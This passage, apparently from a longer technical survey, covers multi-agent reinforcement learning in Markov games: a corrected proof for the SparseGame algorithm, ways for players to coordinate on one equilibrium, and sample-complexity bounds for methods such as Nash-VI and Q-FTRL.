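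*Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) gives a general reason in a proof about one player who repeatedly chooses between two actions with unknown average payoffs. If the player's algorithm learns well and uses no random numbers of its own, its chance of favouring the first action changes continuously with the payoffs, from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The chance is therefore exactly 1/2 for some payoffs, and two independent runs with those payoffs disagree half the time. Separately trained agents for the board game Diplomacy can also end up with incompatible equilibria, as a later section describes.

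### A gap in the published proof

The proof that SparseGame works has a flaw that the same example exposes, even when the players share a run. Let $Q_i[s,T](a)$ be player $i$'s true expected return if the players start with joint action $a$ and follow SparseGame afterwards. Kearns and colleagues claim that

$$\big|\hat V_i[s,T] - V_i[s,T]\big| \;\le\; \max_a \big|\hat Q_i[s,T](a) - Q_i[s,T](a)\big|.$$

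On the left, $\hat V_i$ is the value a single run returns, while $V_i$ is the true expected return averaged over all runs. In the evening game, the right side is almost zero when $m$ is large. But a single run returns about 2 or about 1 for player 1, and the average over runs is 1.5, so the left side is about 0.5 and the inequality fails.

The previous section avoided this problem by drawing the samples for each state once and reusing them, but the published algorithm draws new samples in every call. Its guarantee still holds, but the proof needs a different comparison. No correction appears to have been published, so the following argument is a new derivation.

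Compare the estimate with the true value of the strategies that the run actually selected. If these are $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$, then

$$\big|\hat V_i[s,T] - Q_i[s,T](\hat\alpha,\hat\beta)\big| \;\le\; \max_a \big|\hat Q_i[s,T](a) - Q_i[s,T](a)\big|,$$

because both terms on the left average matrix entries with the same weights. A run that selects the opera returns about 2 for player 1, and the opera really is worth 2 to player 1.

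When the players share a run, $V_i[s,T]$ is the average of $Q_i[s,T](\hat\alpha,\hat\beta)$ over all runs. Let $e_T$ be the maximum over states of the expected size of the largest error in a player's estimated matrix. The average of $\hat V_i[s,T]$ over runs is within $e_T$ of $V_i[s,T]$. A single estimate may be off by 0.5, but the algorithm averages $m$ independent estimates, so these errors mostly cancel.

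We can now bound $e_T$. Rescale the rewards so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and let each player have $n$ actions. Each entry with $T$ steps after it is an average over $m$ recursive calls. The expected result of those calls is off by at most $e_{T-1}$. Sampling adds a further error, and a standard bound on averages limits the expected size of the largest such error among the $n^2$ entries to

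$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2n^2)}{2m}}.$$

So $e_T \le e_{T-1} + \eta$. Since the last step has no error, $e_T \le T\eta$. A player can gain at most twice the matrix error at each step, as before, and these gains add up to at most

$$2\eta\,(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = T(T+1)\,\eta.$$

This argument also requires fewer draws, because it needs only the averages of the estimates in the tree to be accurate, while the original proof needs every estimate to be. For the earlier game with four steps ($T=3$), two actions per player and a permitted gain of 0.1, it needs about 15,000 draws per joint action, compared with 505,000 from the published formula with its unknown constant set to 1. At a billion endpoints per second, the first move would take about two and a half days instead of 260 years.

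The argument fails if the players use independent runs, because they combine $\hat\alpha$ from one run with $\hat\beta$ from another. Their true expected return in the evening game is then 0.75, although the estimates still average 1.5.

### Why zero-sum games escape

In a two-player zero-sum game, independent runs do little harm. Suppose every entry in both players' estimated matrices is within $\Delta$ of the true one. The value of each estimated game is then within $\Delta$ of the true value $v$, by the same reasoning as in Shapley's proof. The row player's strategy guarantees the value of its estimated game in that game and at most $\Delta$ less in the true game, so it guarantees at least $v - 2\Delta$ in the true game. The column player's strategy likewise holds the row player to at most $v + 2\Delta$.

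If both players follow their strategies, the row player's expected payoff lies between $v - 2\Delta$ and $v + 2\Delta$. The upper limit still holds if only the row player deviates, and the lower limit still holds if only the column player deviates. So neither player can gain more than $4\Delta$ by deviating, compared with $2\Delta$ in a common run. This is an approximate version of the rule that players can combine strategies from different equilibria of a zero-sum game.

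The strategies may still differ a lot between runs. If two of the row player's actions are equally good against everything the column player might do, which one a run selects depends on the noise. But the choice hardly matters to either player, since one player's loss is the other's gain. Tijs and Vrieze, in *Perturbation theory for games in normal form and stochastic games*, study how both values and optimal strategies respond to changes in payoffs, transition probabilities and the discount factor.

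In a general-sum game, a player's choice between two actions that are almost equally good for that player can greatly affect another player's payoff. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that amounts to two players who can each do the other a favour worth 1. If doing the favour also raises the giver's payoff by a small amount $\varepsilon$, both do it and each gets $1+\varepsilon$. If it lowers the giver's payoff by $\varepsilon$, neither does it and both get 0. The two games' payoffs differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, but their values differ by more than 1.

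Each of these games has only one CCE, so no selection function can prevent the jump, and computing a CCE instead of a Nash equilibrium doesn't help. The solution of either game is still an approximate solution of the other, since a player who deviates gains at most $\varepsilon$. The difficulty appears one step earlier, when a player deciding whether to enter this state needs to know if it is worth 1 or 0.

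### Sharing a seed or a sampled model

The simplest remedy is for all players to start their random number generators from the same seed. Each then runs SparseGame separately and gets the same result, provided the programs use the same selection function and do identical arithmetic, since even a tiny rounding error can break a tie differently. Sharing the seed takes only one message, and *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats a common seed as a mild assumption.

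The seed should determine the samples but not the actions. If it also determined the actions, a player in matching pennies could work out the opponent's choice and win every time. Each player must draw its action from $\hat\alpha$ or $\hat\beta$ with private random numbers.

A shared seed also causes a problem if players can use it to look ahead. Suppose player 1 first chooses between two states, each with its own evening game. If player 1 can't predict the later runs, it expects a payoff of 1.5 from either state. If it can compute them in advance, it looks for a state where $f$ will select the opera. It finds one with probability 3/4, so its expected payoff is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.75. This gain of 0.25 doesn't shrink with more draws either. It disappears if the players receive new shared random numbers only when they reach each state.

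Alternatively, the players can fix one sampled model for the whole game. They draw $m$ next states once for each state, joint action and number of steps left, and treat these as the only possible next states. When they plan at the first step, they then already account for which event $f$ will select later, so looking ahead gives no extra advantage. Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, prove that an equilibrium of an estimated discounted game is an approximate equilibrium of the true game. They don't show that this equilibrium is close to any of the true game's equilibria.

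Storing such a model takes memory for every state, which is impossible with $10^{500}$ states. A program can instead compute the random numbers for each draw from the seed, the state, the joint action and the number of steps left. It recreates the same draws whenever it returns to a state and needn't store states it doesn't visit.

### Letting a mediator announce the plan

A central program can also compute a CCE of each stage game, draw a joint action and tell each player its action. This takes one message per player at every step. *V-Learning* (2021), an algorithm that lets players learn separately, needs communication only once, at the start, when all players receive the same seed. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) notes that the common seed replaces the "trusted coordinator" in a correlated equilibrium.

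With a CCE, a player who can read the next joint action from the seed may gain by deviating, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors plan. SparseGame avoids this because its common run selects a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, although Kearns and colleagues describe the run as a correlated equilibrium. A player can see both strategies for the current state and still gain almost nothing by deviating.

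### Rounding the estimates

If the players can't share samples, they can try to make their estimates identical by rounding. In the original evening game, rounding every payoff to the nearest 0.1 works because once every estimate is accurate to within 0.05, both runs produce the exact matrix, and $f$ can break the tie by a fixed rule. But if a true payoff is 1.95, one run may round it to 1.9 and the other to 2.0, however accurate their estimates are.

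Xie and colleagues also round payoffs before selecting an equilibrium, but they do it to limit the number of possible stage games. This lets them prove that sampling errors are small for all these games at once. Their algorithm learns a zero-sum game from play and keeps an upper estimate of the payoffs for one player and a lower estimate for the other, so the stage game it has to solve is general-sum. If rounding changes no payoff by more than $\varepsilon$, a CCE of the rounded game is a $2\varepsilon$-CCE of the unrounded one. They leave open whether a better proof could avoid rounding. When their algorithm controls only one player, it solves zero-sum stage games and needs no rounding.

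Fixed rounding cannot guarantee that independent runs agree. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Suppose that, for every coin, an algorithm returned the same accurate estimate in at least two-thirds of runs. Two coins with almost the same bias produce almost the same tosses, so the algorithm would have to return the same estimate most often for both. Changing the bias in small steps eventually gives a coin for which that estimate is wrong. Rounding can limit the algorithm to two likely answers for one coin, and to $d+1$ for $d$ coins, but not to fewer. According to *The Price of List Replicability* (2026), the known method for this takes about $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ tosses, ignoring logarithmic factors.

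Players with independent samples can reach the same answer if they share a few random bits and use them to shift the rounding grid. If two estimates differ by 0.002 and the grid points are 0.1 apart, a random shift separates the estimates with probability 2%. However, a stage game with two players and five actions each has 50 payoffs. To keep the chance of any disagreement at 2%, the estimates must be about 50 times closer together, which takes 2,500 times as many draws. The players need to share very few bits by comparison. For 50 coins and a failure probability of 1%, the formula of Dixon and colleagues gives 13 random bits.

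Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, apply random rounding to value iteration for one player. Two runs on different samples return the same policy with high probability, but the number of draws per state and action grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. For short horizons, Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, reduce the total number of draws to about

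$$\frac{|S|^2 A}{\rho^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the permitted chance of disagreement. They prove that this is nearly the best possible for methods that sample every state and action equally often. With 1,000 states and five actions, $|S|^2A$ is 5 million, whereas ordinary learning depends on $|S|A$, which is 5,000. Both results produce an entire policy and are for small state spaces, so they offer no practical replacement for a shared seed in the game with 500 agents.

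### Smoothing the equilibrium

The players could instead aim for an equilibrium that changes only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) adds risk aversion and proves, under certain conditions, that the equilibrium of a stage game is unique and that its probabilities change at most in proportion to the change in payoffs. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) proves similar properties for a related learning method. With such an equilibrium, independent runs produce nearly the same strategies once their estimates are accurate.

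This stability can greatly reduce the players' payoffs. In the evening game without risk aversion, suppose each player chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected payoff. In the only equilibrium, each player goes to its favourite event with probability 0.57. Player 1 then expects 0.73, which is less than half of the 1.5 from a common run and about the same as with independent coin tosses. It could get 0.86 by always going to the opera. With much less smoothing, the game again has several equilibria, and the players again need a way to choose the same one.

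## Estimating one model for all states, and how many samples that takes

If a program can list all the states of a game, it can sample next states for every state and joint action, treat the results as an estimated game, and solve that game once, working backwards from the last step. It then doesn't need a new look-ahead tree for every state the players reach. Players who share this sampled model also get the same equilibrium, as described earlier.

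### The method and its error

Suppose there are $S$ states, two players with $A$ and $B$ actions, and known rewards between 0 and 1. The program works as follows.

1. For every state $s$, joint action $a$ and number of steps left $h$ from 2 to $H$, draw $m$ next states from the simulator.
2. Estimate each transition probability as the share of the $m$ draws that led to that next state.
3. Run FiniteVI with these estimates in place of the true probabilities, and return its policies.

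The last step needs no draws because nothing follows it.

To bound the error, we again work backwards. When the program reaches the states with $h$ steps left, it already has the values $\hat V_i[s',h-1]$. They depend only on draws for later steps of play, so the draws for the current step are independent of them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that this makes the proof simpler than for a discounted game. For each joint action, the program averages $m$ independent numbers between 0 and $h-1$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, the result is off by more than $\lambda$ with probability at most

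$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\lambda^2}{(h-1)^2}\right).$$

A zero-sum game has $SAB(H-1)$ of these averages. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every average with $h$ steps left is therefore within

$$\lambda_h = (h-1)\sqrt{\frac{L}{2m}}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2SAB(H-1)}{\delta}$$

of its expectation. In a general-sum game there are twice as many averages, which adds only 0.7 to $L$.

An estimated value contains the errors of all later steps, so $\hat V_i[s,h]$ differs from the policies' true expected return by at most $\lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_h$. A player who deviates gains nothing in the estimated game. By the same induction, its true return is at most $\hat V_i[s,h]$ plus that sum. Over the whole game, a player can therefore gain at most

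$$2(\lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_H) = H(H-1)\sqrt{\frac{L}{2m}}.$$

To keep this below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to draw

$$m = \frac{H^2(H-1)^2L}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

next states for each entry. The argument works from every start state, for any selection function, and for CCE as well as Nash equilibria. With more players, the product of all their action counts replaces $AB$.

The argument fails if the program reuses the same draws at every step. Suppose a single player collects 1 for each step in a certain state, and stays there for another step with probability 1/2. Over three steps, its expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. With one fresh draw for each step, the estimates also average 1.75. If the program uses a single draw for both transitions, the player in the estimated model either leaves at once and gets 1 or stays throughout and gets 3, so the estimates average 2. With $m$ shared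 draws, the upward bias shrinks to $0.25/m$, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly.

### A game with 1,000 states

With 1,000 states, ten actions for each player and ten steps, there are 900,000 entries to estimate. The formula gives about 77,000 draws per entry, or 69 billion in total, to ensure with 99% probability that no player can gain more than 1, a tenth of the largest possible return. A simulator that returns a million states per second would take 19 hours.

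If the program could read the transition probabilities, it could compute each entry exactly with only 1,000 multiplications. For a game of this size, sampling is therefore worthwhile only if the program can't read them from the simulator. The program can save memory by drawing the next states for one step at a time, from the last step backwards. It has then already computed the value of each next state it draws, so it can add that value to a running average and discard the draw. Storing the full estimated game would take up to 900 million counts, but would let the program solve it again with different rewards.

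A tree from a single state takes fewer draws only if the horizon is very short. With the same $m$, the two methods compare as follows:

| Steps in the game | Draws for the tree | Draws for the estimated game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100m$ | $100{,}000m$ |
| 3 | $100m + (100m)^2$ | $200{,}000m$ |
| 4 | more than $(100m)^3$ | $300{,}000m$ |
| 10 | more than $(100m)^9$ | $900{,}000m$ |

With three steps, the tree takes fewer draws than the estimated game if $m$ is below 20. With four or more steps, the estimated game takes fewer even at $m = 1$.

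Merging repeated states changes this comparison, because a merged tree never takes more draws than the estimated game. In the ten-step game, it takes only 11% fewer draws if all 1,000 states can occur from the second step on, but 96% fewer if only 50 can occur at each step. With $10^{500}$ states, only the tree is possible.

### Why fewer draws are enough

The simple bound is too pessimistic for long games. It allows next-state values to vary over their full range at every step, but the return of a ten-step game can't change by 9 at each of nine steps.

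A sharper argument uses variances. If the next state's value has standard deviation $\sigma_h$, the average over $m$ draws has standard error $\sigma_h/\sqrt m$. The expected sum of the variances $\sigma_h^2$ over a play is at most the variance of the return, which can't exceed $H^2/4$. The standard deviations then add up to at most about $H^{3/2}/2$, whereas the simple argument only gives a bound proportional to $H^2$.

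This reduces the draws per entry from order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ to order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the horizon multiplies them by 8 instead of 16. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives the total as

$$\frac{H^4SAB}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, for $\varepsilon$ up to $\sqrt H$. The fourth factor of $H$ comes from estimating separate transition probabilities for each step. The theorem covers only the number of samples, not the time it takes to solve the estimated game.

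### Sharper results for discounted zero-sum games

Discounted games use the same transition probabilities at every step, so the fourth factor disappears. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, studied zero-sum games in which the players take turns. Their algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal strategy for each player with about

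$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

draws, for $\varepsilon$ below 1. With 1,000 states, ten actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is 40 million before constants and logarithms. A lower bound for a single player has the same form, so adding an opponent who takes turns costs almost nothing in samples. The algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which updates the values of actions directly and doesn't store estimated transition probabilities. Its running time is proportional to the number of draws, and it stores about one number for each state and action.

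For simultaneous moves, Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analysed the estimated-game method. It finds the equilibrium values with about

$$\frac{SAB}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

draws. They had to deal with the dependence that fresh draws avoid, because the program uses one set of estimated probabilities throughout the endless game. Their proof replaces one state at a time with an absorbing state, which play never leaves and which pays a constant reward. If that reward gives the absorbing state the same value as the original, the values of all other states stay the same. They then depend on the original state's draws only through a single number, and the proof can check a fine grid of possible numbers.

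Accurate values don't guarantee equally good policies. Zhang and colleagues first get policies by solving one more stage game at each state, which takes $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many draws for the same accuracy, or 100 times as many at $\gamma = 0.9$. They avoid the extra draws by using a solver whose policies change only gradually when the estimated values change, such as one that gives both players a small bonus for randomising.

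They also show that any method needs at least about

$$\frac{S(A+B)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

draws, even if it knows the rewards. With ten actions each, the estimated-game method needs 100 draws where the lower bound has 20. More selective sampling can close this gap, as the next section describes.

### Optimistic Nash Value Iteration

Without a simulator, the program can sample from a state only when play reaches it. It has to learn from episodes, which are complete runs of $H$ steps from the start state. Random play may never reach the important states, as in the combination lock, so the program has to deliberately try joint actions on which it has little data.

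Optimistic Nash Value Iteration (Nash-VI), from *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), does this for two-player zero-sum games. One program controls both players while it learns. For every state, joint action and number of steps left, it keeps an upper estimate $\overline Q$ of the row player's return, which starts at $H$, and a lower estimate $\underline Q$, which starts at 0. Each episode then goes as follows.

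1. Work backwards from the last step. For each entry with at least one visit, average the upper values $\overline V$ of the next states seen so far, add the immediate reward and two bonuses, and cap the result at $H$. This is the new $\overline Q$. For $\underline Q$, average the lower values $\underline V$, add the reward, subtract the bonuses, and raise the result to 0 if it is negative.
2. At each state, find a CCE of the stage game in which the row player wants a high $\overline Q$ and the column player wants a low $\underline Q$. Under this plan, the averages of $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ are the state's new upper and lower values.
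3. If the difference between the upper and lower values at the start state is the smallest so far, save the plan.
4. Play one episode with the current plan, and update the counts of visits and transitions.

At the end, the program takes each player's own action probabilities from the saved plan and returns them as two separate policies.

Consider a stage game with returns between 0 and 1. Matching choices are worth 1 to the row player and differing choices 0, and the bonuses add up to 0.1. The program has often tried every joint action except (second, second), which it has never tried. Its estimates are then

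$$\overline Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \underline Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every CCE of this stage game puts probability at least 1/2 on (second, second). Optimism leads both players to try this pair of actions, the row player because it might be worth 1 and the column player because it might be worth 0.

The stage game is general-sum, as in the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, even though the real game is zero-sum. An earlier algorithm, VI-ULCB, computed a Nash equilibrium at this step, which can take far longer than finding a CCE.

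Splitting the CCE into separate policies works here because of the two estimates, although it can fail in a general-sum game, as the separate coin tosses for the opera and the football showed. If the column player follows its own probabilities from the plan and the row player always uses one action, the row player's true return is at most the corresponding average of $\overline Q$, provided that the upper estimates are correct. By the definition of a CCE, that average is at most $\overline V$. In the same way, the column player can't push the row player's return below $\underline V$. The difference $\overline V - \underline V$ at the start state therefore bounds the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, and the program can compute this difference while it runs.

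### What the two bonuses do

The first bonus covers ordinary sampling error. After $t$ visits to an entry, it is a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2\iota}{t}} + \frac{H^2S\iota}{t},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the next state's value and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. Using the variance instead of the full range saves a factor of $H$ in the number of episodes.

The second bonus is a small constant divided by $H$, times the average difference between the upper and lower values of the next states. It covers the error caused by the values depending on the same data as the estimated probabilities. VI-ULCB covered this error by making its first bonus about $\sqrt S$ times as large. The second bonus shrinks as the estimates improve, and it reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of $S$.

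With the variance-based bonus, Liu and colleagues prove that Nash-VI finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium after about

$$\frac{H^3SAB}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^3S^2AB}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, up to constants and logarithms. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the sum of the two players' gains, in play from the start state.

Summaries of the result usually give only the first term, which is larger than the second only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/S$. In the game with 1,000 states and $\varepsilon = 1$, the first term is $10^8$ episodes and the second is $10^{11}$. The second term is so large because of the term $H^2S\iota/t$ in the first bonus. Even if the constant and $\iota$ were both 1, an entry would need 10,000 visits before $H^2S\iota/t$ fell to 10, the largest possible return. Until then, the upper and lower estimates stay at 10 and 0.

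### Episodes and steps

An episode contains $H$ steps, so a count in steps is $H$ times the same count in episodes. Liu and colleagues count episodes and give $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ for Nash-VI. A later paper on memory use, described below, counts steps and lists the same algorithm at $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$.

The following table gives the leading terms in both units. The last column is for 1,000 states, ten steps, ten actions per player and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, again without constants and logarithms.

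| Result | Episodes | Steps | Episodes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, two players | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Nash-VI, two players | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{14}$ |
| VI-ULCB, two players | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Nash-VI for many players | $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{21}$ with five players |

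Nash-VI needs $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ steps, the same as the number of simulator draws for the estimated game. So for very small $\varepsilon$, having to reach states by playing increases the number of samples by at most constant and logarithmic factors. However, Nash-VI's guarantee is weaker because it covers only play from the start state. Nash-VI also needs an enormous number of episodes before the first term of its bound dominates, which the simulator method does not.

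The version for many players finds a Nash equilibrium, a correlated equilibrium or a CCE, depending on the solver for the stage games, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the most any player can gain by deviating. It needs more episodes partly because neither the second bonus nor the variance-based bonus works in the general-sum proof. The product $\prod_i A_i$ is a bigger problem, since each additional player with ten actions multiplies the number of episodes by ten.

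### Learning before the rewards are known

Sometimes a designer wants to try several reward functions in the same world. The estimated-game method can reuse its samples for this, because its sampling doesn't depend on the rewards. Zhang and colleagues show that the factor $AB$ is unavoidable when the rewards arrive after sampling. Those rewards could make any joint action decisive, so the program must have sampled every joint action well.

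Liu and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for learning by playing, and give an algorithm called VI-Zero for this case. It sets all rewards to zero and adds only a bonus for uncertainty, so it explores the states and joint actions with the most uncertain estimates. Afterwards, for each reward function in a list fixed in advance, any Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is an approximate equilibrium of the real one.

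VI-Zero needs about $H$ times as many episodes as one run of Nash-VI, and this number grows only logarithmically with the number of reward functions. With ten steps, VI-Zero therefore needs fewer episodes than running Nash-VI separately for each reward function once there are more than roughly a dozen of them.

### Improvements since 2021

Later work on two-player games has mainly reduced memory and the number of steps before the good bounds apply. Nash-VI stores transition counts, which takes memory proportional to $S^2ABH$, or a billion numbers in the example. Q-learning can use less memory because it works with values instead of transition counts. But an early version for these games, Nash Q-learning, needed more samples, and its memory grew with the number of steps played.

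*Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) reduced the number of samples Q-learning needs by splitting each next-state value into a reference value and a correction. The algorithm can average the reference values over many past visits. The corrections are small, so a few recent visits are enough to estimate them. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ steps, as Nash-VI does. But this bound applies only after about $S^6A^4B^4H^{28}$ steps, which is $10^{54}$ in the example.

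*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, conference 2024, preprint late 2025) presents ME-Nash-QL, an algorithm that reduces both this threshold and the memory needed. It combines reference values with upper and lower estimates and a CCE at each state, and stops updating the reference values early. Its memory use is proportional to $SABH$, or a million numbers in the example, and it returns a single pair of policies that the players can follow independently.

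For small $\varepsilon$, ME-Nash-QL needs $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ steps, the same leading term as Nash-VI. Its bound applies after $SABH^{10}$ steps, compared with $S^3ABH^4$ for Nash-VI, so it applies sooner only if there are more than $H^3$ states. In the example, $S$ is exactly $H^3$, and both thresholds are $10^{15}$ steps. With 100,000 states, they would be $10^{17}$ for ME-Nash-QL and $10^{21}$ for Nash-VI.

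Li and colleagues give Go as an example with many more states than $H^3$, putting the number at $2^{361}$, or about $10^{108}$. The example supports the comparison of formulas, but the algorithm could not be run on Go because no computer could store even one number per state. Their version for many players is a larger theoretical advance. It needs $H^4S\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ steps, a factor of $HS$ fewer than the 2021 result, but this still grows with the product of the action counts.

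Other work removes the bonuses, which are hard to design when a neural network or another formula replaces the table. *Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) fits a model to the data but favours models in which players could gain a lot by deviating from the current policies, which leads the players to test those deviations. If the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features with $d$ unknown weights, the method finds an $\varepsilon$-CCE for $n$ players after about $nd^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $nd^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The number of states doesn't appear in these bounds, but without such structure $d$ would have to be about as large as the full table of transition probabilities.

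*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a guarantee for the policies in the latest round of learning, so the players don't have to average or store old ones. The guarantee covers zero-sum games in which the players see only the results of the actions they take.

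## Many players: avoiding the product of the action sets

Ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions but only 50 individual actions in total. The methods described so far sample every joint action, so each new player multiplies the work by five. A program can avoid this by having each player learn only how good its own actions are against the others' current strategies. The number of samples then grows with the sum of the players' action counts, or even with only the largest of them.

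### Learning only about one's own actions

The program again works backwards from the last step and simulates many rounds of play in each stage game. Each simulated player follows a no-regret rule, such as regret matching, so the average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

A no-regret rule needs the expected return from each of the player's actions while the others follow their current policies. With nine opponents who have five actions each, this is an average over $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ combinations of their actions. The program can estimate it from samples, each made by drawing one action for each opponent and then one next state. The accuracy depends on the number of samples, not on the number of action combinations or states.

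### Q-FTRL

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, developed this idea into an algorithm called Q-FTRL. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", a family of no-regret rules. The algorithm sets the values after the last step to zero and works backwards one step at a time. At each step, it starts with uniformly random policies and runs $K$ rounds. In round $k$ it does the following at every state $s$.

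1. For each player $i$ and each of its actions $b$, draw an action for every other player from that player's current policy. Ask the simulator for a next state $s'$ after the resulting joint action $a$.
2. Set $q_i^k(b) = r_i(s,a) + \hat V_i[s',h-1]$.
3. Update the running estimate: $Q_i^k(b) = (1-\alpha_k)\,Q_i^{k-1}(b) + \alpha_k\, q_i^k(b)$.
4. Make the next policy $\pi_i^{k+1}(b)$ proportional to $e^{\eta_{k+1} Q_i^k(b)}$.

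The two learning rates are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{c\log K}{k-1+c\log K}, \qquad \eta_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{\log K}{\alpha_k H}},$$

where $c$ is a constant of at least 24. The players start cautiously and become more decisive. With ten steps, $K = 1{,}000$ and $c = 24$, an action whose estimate is higher by 1 gets 2.3 times the probability of the other action after the first round, and nine times after the last.

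The resulting plan picks one round at random, and each player then draws its action from its own policy in that round. Round $k$ has probability $w_k = \alpha_k\prod_{j>k}(1-\alpha_j)$, which favours late rounds so strongly that the first half hardly matters. The value passed back to the previous step is

$$\hat V_i[s,h] = \min\Big\{h,\ \sum_{k=1}^K w_k \sum_b \pi_i^k(b)\,q_i^k(b) + \beta_i(s)\Big\}.$$

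The bonus $\beta_i(s)$ makes up for sampling errors. It is large enough that, with high probability, $\hat V_i$ is at least what the player could get by deviating in the sampled game:

$$\beta_i(s) = c_b\sqrt{\frac{\iota^3}{KH}}\ \sum_{k=1}^K w_k\Big(\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_i^k}(q_i^k) + H\Big).$$

Here $c_b$ is a constant, $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor, and the variance of $q_i^k(b)$ is taken over $b$ drawn from the player's current policy.

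Using the variance in the bonuses reduces the number of rounds needed for long games. The variances over a whole play add up to only about $H^2$, for the same reason as in the estimated-game method, so the bonuses total about $H^{3/2}/\sqrt K$, and $K \approx H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough. A single variance can be of order $H^2$. If it were that large at every step, the bonuses would add up to order $H^{5/2}/\sqrt K$, and the program would need about $H^5/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

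Each round takes one draw per state and individual action. Over all steps, Q-FTRL finds an $\varepsilon$-CCE with about

$$\frac{H^4 S\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

draws, up to constants and logarithms, for any $\varepsilon$ up to $H$. In two-player zero-sum games, each player can average its own policies separately, and the result is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The policies depend only on the state and the number of steps left.

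*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower bound of the same form with $\max_i A_i$ in place of the sum. Any method that uses fewer draws than a constant times this bound fails on some game with probability at least 1/4. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* gives a short argument for a similar bound on learning by playing. If all players but one have only a single action, the game is a single-player problem, and the known lower bound for such problems applies.

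The sum is at most $n$ times the largest action count, so Q-FTRL is optimal up to constants and logarithms when the number of players is fixed. With ten players who have five actions each, a factor of ten remains between the bounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that a method can close this gap without needing more draws for long horizons, but the question is still open.

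### Why the samples must follow the current policies

A single player with a simulator can usually spread its draws evenly over states and actions, but with many players, doing so wastes almost all of the draws. Suppose player 1's first action gives a payoff of 1 if all nine other players choose their own first action and 0 otherwise, while its second action always gives 0.1. If the program draws the others' actions evenly, the payoff of 1 occurs about once in two million draws, so the first action appears to be worth almost nothing.

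That is correct as long as the others play at random. But if each of them learns to choose its first action 90% of the time, all nine do so with probability $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, and player 1's first action becomes the better one. The program would discover this almost at once by drawing from their current policies. If it instead reweighted its old draws to match the new policies, the rare useful draw would have a weight of about 757,000, and the estimate would be unreliable until the program had made many millions of draws.

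Q-FTRL's samples suit only one set of rewards. A designer who changes the rewards has to run the algorithm again, whereas the estimated-game method can reuse its data.

### How much the logarithms matter

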